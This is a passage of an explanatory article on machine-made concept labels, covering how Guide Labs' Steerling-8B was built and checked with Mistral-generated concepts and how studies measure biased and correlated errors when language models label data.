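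While labeling, GPT-4.1 also sees 25 images that strongly activate the pattern, which could keep its labels close to what the classifier detects. To test their influence, the researchers used CUB's own concepts and replaced 5 of the 25 images with images of an unrelated concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the original concept as "present" in 23.2 percent of new images showing the unrelated concept, compared with 19.8 percent of other images without the original concept, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers find this reassuring because a few bad examples do little harm. But the result also suggests that GPT-4.1 relies mainly on the concept's name, so the images may not make up for a name that describes the pattern badly.

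The choice of AI also changes the list. De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure with InternVL3.5, an open model, in place of GPT-4.1. The classifiers and their internal patterns stayed the same, but InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, many of them similar enough to merge. The bird list shrank from 278 concepts to 195, and the ImageNet list from 2,648 to 1,768. The researchers also changed the model that decides which names to merge, which may explain part of why the lists shrank. With the new names and labels, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2 to 56.8 percent.

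## A language model trained on 33,732 machine-made concepts

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. It extends the CBM idea from classifying images to writing text. The score it gives each possible next word is a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a remainder. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. AI models created nearly all of its 33,732 labeled concepts. Mistral-Small-3.1 (Mistral for short), a model with 24 billion parameters, did most of this work. It tagged the texts, named the concepts and graded the results.

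In one demonstration, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. Steerling-8B answers and lists the concepts that contributed most, including "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using such lists to audit harmful outputs. If a prompt leads the model to write instructions for an explosive device, a developer can look up the concepts behind the answer and suppress them without retraining the model. An earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, gives a few similar examples of removing unwanted concepts. Such an audit is informative only if what the developer understands by a concept's name matches what the concept represents inside the model.

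### Tagging 44 million pieces of text

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that suited a general language model. Dictionaries of frequent words miss longer ideas, patterns found inside other networks may mean nothing to people, and lists for tasks such as detecting toxicity are too narrow. Guide Labs therefore built its own pipeline, Atlas, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes in detail.

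Atlas starts with 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic writing, mathematics, computer code, and questions with answers. It splits them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, usually about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral reads each chunk and fills in a form with four to six fields. For web pages, the fields cover the topic, the purpose, the tone and minor details. One chunk, for example, explains how a video game raises the odds of finding a rare "shiny" Pokémon. Mistral gave it topic tags such as "gaming" and "shiny-mechanics", the purpose "how-to", the tone "neutral" and the minor-detail tag "random-generation".

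Guide Labs chose Mistral mainly because it filled in the form reliably. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, models from the Phi family got stuck in loops, and Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. With 44 million chunks, a formatting error in 1 percent of answers would waste 440,000 of them. Mistral was the smallest model that avoided these problems. Reliable formatting is a sensible criterion for a long job, but it is little evidence that Mistral and a reader would call the same passages "neutral" in tone.

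### From 14 million tags to 33,606 concepts

Mistral produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Atlas turns them into concepts in five steps:

1. A small language model converts each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together.
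3. Mistral rates how coherent each group is, on a scale from 1 to 10. A group needs at least 9 for the tags at its center, 8 for randomly chosen ones and 7 for those at its edge. About 17,000 groups fail, such as one containing "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have similar spellings but no common meaning.
4. Mistral reads 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and writes a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
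5. Another model finds names and descriptions that are nearly the same, and a language model writes a joint name for each set. Two or three rounds of merging reduce about 62,000 concepts to 33,606.

Guide Labs argues that the language model names structure already in the data rather than making concepts up. The texts do constrain the result, since a concept needs many similar tags to form a group. But Mistral generates the tags, so a distinction missing from them cannot become a concept. The third step also removes groups that Mistral doesn't rate as coherent, much as Oikarinen and colleagues deleted concepts that CLIP didn't detect.

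The first step can introduce a systematic error because Atlas converts each distinct tag only once, without the text it came from, so the same tag always leads to the same concept. For example, "functions" is one of the 50 most common tags. In a chunk of mathematics it probably refers to rules such as f(x) = x², and in a chunk of code to reusable pieces of a program. Both chunks get the same concept from this tag, even if Mistral interpreted both correctly.

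### Which choices people made

Guide Labs wrote the remaining 126 concepts itself: about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to alignment. An AI model then labeled each chunk by picking the concepts that applied from the finished list.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which texts to sample, and which fields the tags fill | Guide Labs |
| Tags for each chunk | Mistral |
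| Which tags belong together | An embedding model and a clustering algorithm |
| Which groups are coherent enough to keep | Mistral, with cutoffs set by Guide Labs |
| Names and descriptions of the groups | Mistral |
| Lists of tones, demographic references and alignment categories | Guide Labs |
| Labels for the full training data | A small annotator model trained on AI-made labels |
| Scores for the tags, concepts and labels | Mistral, with small human checks of the tags and concepts |

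When Guide Labs sorted the concepts by Library of Congress subject headings, 38 percent fell under science, 15 percent each under technology and the social sciences, and 8 percent under medicine. Algebra, geometry and analysis alone have more than 3,700 concepts. Guide Labs says this distribution comes from the training data and not from an editorial choice.

That explanation is doubtful. Web text and AI-written rephrasings of it make up about 84 percent of the tokens in Steerling-8B's main training run, but Guide Labs balanced the Atlas sample across five categories, only one of which was web text. The clustering also counts each distinct tag once, however often it occurs, so a technical field with thousands of rare terms can fill more groups than everyday subjects that Mistral describes with the same few tags. As a result, the vocabulary has fine distinctions in mathematics and probably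 coarser ones in family life or friendship, although most people would find the everyday concepts easier to check.

### A small model labels the rest

Steerling-8B's main training data consist of about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as Mistral had tagged. Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to label them. The annotator is based on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It was trained on about 2.3 million chunks, chosen to include enough examples of rare concepts. A chunk counted as an example of a concept if Mistral had given it any tag from the group that became that concept. Steerling-8B then learned from the annotator's labels.

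Mistral's tags are positive-only labels, meaning they mark concepts as present but never as absent. To account for this, Guide Labs trained the annotator with a loss in which one part uses only the concepts the tags support, and another part, designed for such labels, discourages overconfident predictions about the rest.

The finished annotator scores every concept for every chunk and keeps those above a threshold, up to a maximum number. In Guide Labs' test, it kept about eight concepts per chunk. Steerling-8B's loss then treats the other 33,700 or so as absent. This is more defensible than it would be for Mistral's raw tags, because the annotator scored each concept. But some of the omitted concepts will be present, either scoring just below the threshold or scoring above it and being dropped because the chunk has reached the maximum. As with Labeler C's unlabeled texts, these omissions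 lower the student's target for concepts that are present.

### How the concepts enter the model

Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and can complete several at once. At each position it computes a list of 4,096 numbers, h, and its concept module splits this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the 33,732 labeled concepts. Each concept i has its own list of 4,096 numbers, Kᵢ, and the model estimates a probability kᵢ that the concept is present, so that

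k = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ

The second part, u, has the same form but comes from about 101,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops on its own during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the score for each possible token y is also a sum:

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

where W(y) is a list of weights for that token. Suppose "Risk and Danger" has a probability of 0.5 and its list of numbers matches the token "risk" with a strength of 4. The concept then adds 2 to that token's score. As in the woodpecker example, the explanation is a list of such products.

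The annotator labels whole chunks, but the model predicts concepts for single tokens. To compare the two, Guide Labs computes the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk. If kₜ is its predicted probability at token t, then

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

The concept loss is the usual cross-entropy between this probability and the chunk's label. If the label is "present", a probability of 0.9 at any single token is enough for a low loss. If the label is "absent", the probability has to be very low at every token, because even 1 percent at each of 150 tokens gives a 78 percent chance that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk. A missing label therefore pushes the concept's probability down across the whole chunk.

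Early in training, Guide Labs also feeds the annotator's labels into the model by computing k from them instead of from the model's own predictions. This resembles the independent training of Koh and colleagues and is meant to prevent leakage. The share of cases that use the labels falls from all to half during the main run. It then falls to zero in a shorter second run on 150 billion tokens, because users' texts won't have labels. From then on, training to predict text can push extra information into the labeled concepts.

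Guide Labs used a smaller model to test what happens if this share falls to zero too early. The model predicted text just as well, but its concepts had a much weaker connection to suitable words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating of this connection stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. The annotator's labels therefore affect which words a concept promotes as well as when the model detects it.

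The concept module seems to reduce the model's ability only modestly. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2 percent for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 60.0 percent for Llama 3 8B, which used about 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, adding the module made text prediction slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale.

### Mistral grades the labels

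To check the pipeline, Guide Labs had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each tag or concept was to its chunk. The instructions define 1 as "not present", 3 as moderately present and 5 as central to the text. A score of 2 means a tangential connection or a surface-level mention, and Guide Labs counts it as a success.

| What Mistral rated | Number of ratings | Average | Share rated at least 2 |
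|---|---|---|---|
| Its own tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% of chunk averages |

The labels that Steerling-8B learned from have the lowest average rating, 2.94. Guide Labs suggests that positive-only training and the limits on the number of predictions may explain the drop. The last figure in the table is also less strict than the two above it, because it is based on the average rating for each chunk. A chunk with three labels rated 1, 1 and 4 has an average of 2 and passes, even though two of its labels are wrong by the judge's standard.

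The errors also seem to be spread unevenly. When Guide Labs averaged the annotator's ratings for each concept separately, the averages centered near 3.3, well above the 2.94 average for all labels together. This can only happen if the concepts that the annotator assigns most often tend to get lower ratings. Some common concepts may have become catch-all labels, which would affect Steerling-8B more than errors in rare concepts because common concepts appear far more often in its training data.

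The ratings cover only labels that the pipeline assigned. If a chunk discusses vaccination and grief but gets only the label "vaccination", it can receive a perfect score. The check therefore estimates precision under a generous standard and does not measure recall. Guide Labs does not rely on the usual measures of precision and recall here because positive-only labels distort them, but the ratings can't detect omissions either.

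A high score from Mistral for its own tags is weak evidence, since Mistral may repeat its tagging mistakes when grading. Human raters, who scored the tags and the derived concepts for 50 chunks each, offer some independent support. Their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, and Guide Labs concludes that Mistral's scores are, if anything, too strict.

Fifty chunks are enough to show that the labels are not generally absurd, but too few to find systematic errors. An error that affects one chunk in 100 has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 50. At about four concepts per chunk, the sample covers less than 1 percent of the library. Guide Labs reports only Mistral's ratings for the annotator's predictions, so the only labels that directly trained Steerling-8B have no published human check.

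### What people thought of the names

Guide Labs recognized that an LLM judge can't show whether people would understand the concepts, because a language model can give even a meaningless group of tags a plausible name. It therefore ran a human study in two phases. Both used lists of words that are unusually common in the chunks labeled with a concept. For a word w and a concept c, the measure is

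lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "vaccine" makes up 1 percent of the words in chunks with a certain label but only 0.01 percent of words overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They named each list and rated how clearly its words pointed to one recognizable concept. They rated the list as recognizable in 55 percent of the 303 responses, borderline in 27 percent, and incoherent or noisy in 17 percent.

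In the second phase, eight people rated how well several candidate names fit the word list for each of 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and didn't rate names they had written themselves. Some candidates were wrong names included to test the raters' attention, taken either from a concept with a similar embedding or from a neighboring concept in the library classification. A few lists also came with a deliberately vague name.

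| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Neighboring concept in the classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately vague name | 1.62 |

In direct comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human one with a probability of 62 percent, give or take about 4 points. Its advantage was larger for clear word lists than for confusing ones. Guide Labs takes this as a sign that Mistral was naming real patterns, since a model that was only good at producing plausible phrases should do equally well on both.

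Mistral based its names on 50 to 100 tags per group, while the people had only the word lists, so the two did not do quite the same task. However, the raters judged every name against the word lists, which gave the human names an advantage. The result is good evidence that Mistral's names usually suit the words associated with a concept. But it covers only 34 of the 33,732 concepts, so it is weak evidence about any particular one, and Guide Labs says that later uses may need audits of individual concepts. The sample also probably included none of the 126 concepts for tone, demographic references and alignment, which matter most for safety.

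A name can fit the word list even if many of the labels are wrong. Suppose half of the chunks labeled "vaccination" are about other subjects. "Vaccine" then makes up about 0.5 percent of the words in the labeled chunks, so its lift falls from 100 to 50, which is probably still enough to put it near the top of the list. If the annotator instead misses 90 percent of the texts about vaccination at random, the lift doesn't change. In both cases, people would see much the same words and approve the same name.

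The participants named groups that Atlas had already formed, so the study also did not test whether people would divide up texts in this way. If they had sorted the chunks themselves, they might, for example, have separated honest advice from disguised advertising. The two can use almost the same words, so a word list would not show that such a distinction was missing. The study therefore supports Mistral's choice of names much more than its choice of concepts.

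### What improves when interpretability improves

The main claim of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is that larger models become easier to understand. Guide Labs trained models of many sizes and tracked four measures, all of which improved with more computing power. A fifth measure, the steering score, comes from a separate test of what happens when a user strengthens a concept. The table shows Steerling-8B's results and the standard for each measure.

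| Measure | Steerling-8B | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | The annotator's labels |
| Known concept alignment | 3.77 out of 5 | Mistral's rating |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 1.55 | Statistical overlap between labeled and discovered concepts |
| Concept contribution | 88% | Arithmetic on the model's own scores |
| Steering concept score | 1.25 out of 2 | Mistral's rating |

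None of these measures compares Steerling-8B's predicted concepts with human labels. A falling concept loss means that larger models match the annotator more closely on new text. In Diochnos's terms, the disagreement rate is lower, but the risk is still unknown.

The size of the concept loss is also hard to interpret, because almost every label is "absent". The figure seems to be an average over all concepts. If a typical chunk has eight labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would already have an average loss of about 0.0022. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative result, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting labeled concepts, so the model clearly ranks concepts far better than chance. But the AUC was presumably also measured against the annotator's labels, since no others cover the whole library.

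Known concept alignment, the rating that stalled when the labels dropped out too early, is Mistral's score for how well a concept's most promoted tokens fit its name and description. The score does measure something real, since a concept called "academic publishers" should promote tokens such as "ISBN" and "Penguin", and no loss in the main training run rewarded this directly. But Mistral also wrote most of the names it is checking, although in its instructions the names are described as "human-assigned". That is true of at most 126 concepts, the ones from Guide Labs' own lists.

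Guide Labs regards its human study as support for using Mistral as a judge here. The study found that people can do a similar task and that they like Mistral's names. But it didn't compare Mistral's ratings with people's ratings of the same tokens, so it doesn't show whether Mistral can replace human raters.

The discovered concepts include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) compares them with the labeled concepts. On a coherence score computed from the model's internal numbers, the labeled concepts mostly fell between 0.35 and 0.45 and the discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. An LLM that looked at each concept's top tokens and name rated both groups at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness. Guide Labs reads this as a sign that the discovered concepts may be just as crisp, but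 it could also mean that the LLM gives similar ratings to anything with a plausible name.

### Do the labeled concepts drive the output?

Soon after the release, a critic on an online forum objected that the labeled concepts might have no real effect on what Steerling-8B writes. Training can make a model's internal signals match the labels without making the model depend on those signals. If that happened here, the explanations would not describe how the model produces its text.

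In its release post, Guide Labs argues for the architecture on the grounds that the concepts lie on the path to the output. The final layer computes every score from k, u and ε, so each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly, and editing a concept changes the scores by a predictable amount. The post also reports that the concept module supplies over 84 percent of the contributions to the scores and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

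The exact sum doesn't show that the model relies on its concepts, because the residual is defined as ε = h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to h. If the module predicted different concepts for a text, the residual would change to compensate and the final layer would receive the same numbers. Even concepts assigned at random would give an exact list of contributions. Pressure to use the concepts has to come from training. Guide Labs randomly drops the residual during training, at a rate of 10 percent in the main run and 30 percent in the second, and the output then depends only on the two kinds of concept.

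The 84 percent figure and the later 88 percent figure are better evidence, but both combine labeled and discovered concepts. There are three times as many discovered concepts as labeled ones, and they are trained to capture whatever the labeled ones leave out of h. The total could therefore be high even if the labeled concepts contributed little. The benchmark test has the same limitation because it removes only the residual. Removing only the labeled concepts would test the critic's objection more directly.

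Steering experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. Guide Labs took 72 random concepts and added each one's list of numbers to the model's internal state while it wrote. Mistral then rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read. After the main training run, the results were:

| Method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
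| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding a concept clearly changed what the model wrote, so the concepts aren't just labels for display. But the text was worse than with an ordinary prompt, and steering often failed for less frequent concepts. About a third never became active in the concept module, however strongly Guide Labs added them. The experiment also doesn't show that the model relied on "Risk and Danger" when it answered the question about savings, because it only tested what happens when someone adds a concept.

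Guide Labs attributed the failures to the model never having seen such additions in training, so it included them in the second run, using a dataset of about 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual tokens. One new loss rewards the model for activating a concept that has been added to its state. Another rewards it for choosing tokens with a high lift for that concept. The concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. The second loss teaches the model to write words typical of chunks with a given label, and Mistral judges whether those words express the concept. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model can learn to express the wrong concept more reliably, and only a judge that doesn't make the same mistake would detect this.

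## Measured biases of language models as labelers

Social scientists also use language models to label text, for example to count hateful tweets or right-wing statements in party manifestos. They often have human labels for the same texts, so they can measure how often a model is wrong and whether its errors lean in one direction. Guide Labs lacks human labels for almost all of its training data. The social scientists don't train student models on the labels, but their results show what kind of errors a student model would be trained on.

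### Errors that change a study's conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies. They had 18 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o, produce 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether two groups of texts differ by more than chance would explain. One hypothesis was that the British Conservatives' manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

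| Source of labels | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two values, the first column and the sum of the next two columns. GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of all the models, but its labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did.

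Errors that are the same in both groups can't easily explain this. Suppose the true share of hostile posts is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, and the labeler has the same miss rate a and false-alarm rate b in both. On average, the measured difference is

(1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

A labeler with the same error rates in every group shrinks real differences between groups but doesn't create new ones. A labeler whose error rates vary by group can create them. Suppose that 20 percent of posts in each of two groups are hostile, and that the labeler misses a tenth of these in both groups but wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless posts in the first group and 15 percent in the second. It will label 22 percent of posts hostile in the first group and 30 percent in the second.

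Baumann and colleagues also compared the models' labels with artificial labels that had the same F1 but random errors. For several models and tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions. Some of the overall risk comes from borderline cases, where a few changed labels can push a result across the threshold for significance. The rate of false differences approached 70 percent near that threshold, but wrong conclusions remained common far from it.

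F1 was a poor guide to the risk of wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict this risk, but it explained only 15 percent of the variation. F1 accounted for 8 percent of that explained portion, and prompt design for less than 1 percent.

For 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A dishonest researcher could therefore choose a model and prompt to get a significant result.

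Larger models reduced the risk, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered it by only 5 points for Llama models. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labeled sample lowered it by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Human labels helped more. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no AI labels, the rate of false differences was about 10 percent. Adding AI labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30 and 38 percent.

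Two statistical methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, use a human-labeled sample to correct for the AI's errors. Both greatly reduced the rate of false differences, and confidence-driven inference brought it down to the 5 percent that researchers normally accept. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, and in some cases the miss rate rose by 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20 percent. AI labels reduced that risk only when human labels were very scarce.

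### Opposite errors on the same tweets

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each on six tasks with English tweets. On the two tasks about harmful speech, their miss rates and false-alarm rates differed widely:

| Model | Hate speech: missed | Hate speech: false alarms | Offensive language: missed | Offensive language: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
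| Zephyr-7B | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr rarely labels a tweet offensive, even when it is. Mistral-7B and Qwen label most harmless tweets hateful. In the hate speech task, human labelers marked 43 percent of the tweets as hateful, while Mistral-7B marked 75 percent and Qwen 71 percent.

Zephyr labeled 43 percent of the tweets hateful, which matched the actual share only because two kinds of error canceled out. It missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9 percent of the harmless ones as hateful, and each kind of error affected 13.6 percent of all tweets. So more than a quarter of its labels were wrong, but comparing only the overall shares would not have revealed these errors.

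On tweets about abortion, all three models marked fewer writers as opposed to abortion than people did. People marked 67.5 percent as opposed, Zephyr marked 28 percent, and the other two models marked 44 percent each. All three models also gave the label "none" too often.

Kotte attributes these patterns to social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable. This explanation is hard to test because it would explain both a model that avoids the label "hate speech" and one that overuses it. The models differ both in their original training and in how their developers trained them to behave, and Kotte does not claim to have separated the effects of the two. A weak model might also answer "none" because it can't work out what a short tweet implies. The abortion result comes from 280 tweets, and much larger models may err differently.

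Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Telling Mistral-7B to care about safety and fairness lowered its estimate of opposition to abortion from 44 to 37 percent, further from the human figure. Letting it reason first raised the estimate to 54 percent, but letting Qwen reason first lowered its estimate from 44 to 41 percent.

Prompts can also assign the labeler an identity. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 Bangla comments from social media and had 17 models sort them into five kinds of harmful speech or "not hateful". They told each model that it was, for example, a female annotator, then repeated the request with the opposite identity. Qwen2.5-7B changed 0.86 percent of its labels when "female" became "not female", while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45 percent when "journalist" became "not journalist".

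A labeler that ignores such instructions isn't necessarily accurate. Qwen's F1 was only a little above 0.41 in the category where Hasan and colleagues praise its consistency. A changed label isn't always an error either, since real women and men sometimes disagree about hate speech, and a model told to judge as a woman may be following that instruction. Changes caused by the prompt's format, such as bullet points instead of a sentence, are harder to justify. Hasan and colleagues tried four prompt formats, and several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, were unstable across them.

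Larger models were not consistently better in this study, though most of the 17 models are now old. The six categories also overlap, and merging or removing some of them improved accuracy. Removing "offensive" improved it most. Asking the models to explain their labels didn't expose the errors, because their explanations closely resembled those written by people even when the label was wrong. The automatic similarity scores behind this finding tend to be high for almost any fluent text, so they may overstate the resemblance.

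### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Taking a majority vote among several models can cancel out their individual biases only if the models make different mistakes.

*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) compared AI labelers with human coders on 2,459 YouTube replies to satire and other videos. It combined four models with up to five prompts to get about 20 AI labelers. Most of them agreed with the human label about 85 percent of the time on whether a reply is rational, one of the concepts tested.

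If 20 labelers each matched the human label on 85 percent of replies and made independent errors, all 20 would match it on about 4 percent of the replies (0.85 to the power 20), and at least 13 would match it on nearly every reply. Instead, all 20 matched it on about 20 percent, and at least 13 matched it on only about 80 percent. The labelers therefore tended to make errors on the same replies. The simulated labelers that best matched this pattern agreed on the easy replies and, on the rest, made random errors around the models' most common answer rather than the human label.

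These shared errors changed the result of the original comparison. Replies to satire did not differ significantly in rationality from other replies when humans did the labeling, but they looked more rational with every AI labeler. For most AI labelers, the difference from the human result was significant.

Picking the labeler with the highest F1 didn't solve the problem. Across all concepts, F1 had no significant relation to the size of this distortion, and for rationality the labelers with higher F1 distorted the result more. This may be because the human correlation for rationality was already close to zero. Noisy labels weaken any correlation, so a very poor labeler could come close to the human result by accident, as one labeler with an accuracy of 45 percent did.

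The 20 labelers of Stolwijk and colleagues are built on four models and mostly use the same instructions, so some agreement is unsurprising. But models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

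When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade another's answers, the grader marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Each grader therefore overrated models weaker than itself, and often overrated those from its own company the most.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how much a panel of such models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each pair of sentences was the majority answer of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

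k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. The shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs that every model got wrong.

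None of the obvious remedies worked well. Judges from the same model family were only slightly more alike than judges from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's value to 1.9 votes. Letting the models reason first had a similar effect. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and for those pairs the majority answer may not be the only reasonable one. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. People also share errors, but fewer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

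Language models' errors are also correlated on tasks other than judging sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Ignoring the correlation between models' errors can reverse a label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a constructed example with three models, two of which share much of their training data and tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A standard method that treats the three votes as independent gives a 96 percent probability that the concept is present. Accounting for the dependence lowers that probability to 3 percent.

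Labeler B marked harmless dialect texts as hostile. Checking its labels against another company's model would help less than it seems. If both models learned from similar web pages to associate the dialect with hostility, they would produce the same wrong label.

### How well people agree with each other

All of these studies count disagreement with the human label as an error, but sometimes the human label is wrong or the text allows two readings. If a tired coder marks a plainly rational reply as irrational, 20 good labelers will all be counted as wrong. This is unlikely with Kohli's 100 people per item, but most datasets have only a few labels per text.

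Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with people without treating either as correct. They took one concept, such as "negative campaigning" or "moral rhetoric", from each of 14 political science studies, and used 100 texts per concept. The three researchers and 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5 from April 2026, labeled the texts separately with the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

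On the seven concepts where the people agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven, the people's agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. For "emotive rhetoric", the three people agreed no better than chance, so a language model could hardly learn a single human concept from their labels.

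People and models also tended to struggle with the same texts. On the clearer concepts, the models matched the third person's label about 89 percent of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66 percent when those two disagreed. The models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the people.

For one concept, whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new rules were harder to follow. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three people considerably less than the models did.

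Nakamura and colleagues conclude that nobody should automatically prefer a careful human's label to a recent model's. Their evidence supports this for overall agreement, though they note that a trained team would probably agree more than three people who never discussed a case. But a model can agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still be biased toward one label. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 texts as hostile, with 15 texts in common, so they disagree on 10. A model that marks all 25 texts marked by either coder, plus 5 others, also disagrees with each coder on 10 texts, but it marks 50% more texts as hostile than either coder does.

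They also suggest using disagreement between models to find the texts that people should review. This works for texts that are ambiguous to everyone, but it would miss the cases in Kohli's experiment where nine models agreed on the wrong answer.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions. But they had already removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so many of their tasks had perfect agreement by construction, and the test was unlikely to detect a link. Their result does show that labels from models, at least up to GPT-4o, can lead to wrong conclusions even on texts that people find clear.

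A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted 1,150 web documents by subject, education level and similar categories, and each agreed more with two language models than with the other people. Consistently giving the majority's answer can produce this result without superhuman judgment. If each person independently gives the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time, two people agree on 68 percent of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²), while a labeler that always gives the majority's answer agrees with each of them on 80 percent.

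### Estimating what a group thinks

For a concept such as "toxic", the average view of some group may be the best available reference. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, ask who estimates that average better, a person or a model. Their target f* is the average judgment of a group's members on a text, for example the share of women who find a comment toxic. They write an estimate as

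estimate = f* + representation bias + processing bias + random error

Representation bias comes from a wrong picture of who is in the group. An older person guessing how young people would judge the slang word "slay" may think only of the few young people they know. Processing bias arises when someone turns that picture into a judgment. The same person may remember a young relative using the word but still think it is violent.

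If r and q are the averages of the two biases, the squared total bias is

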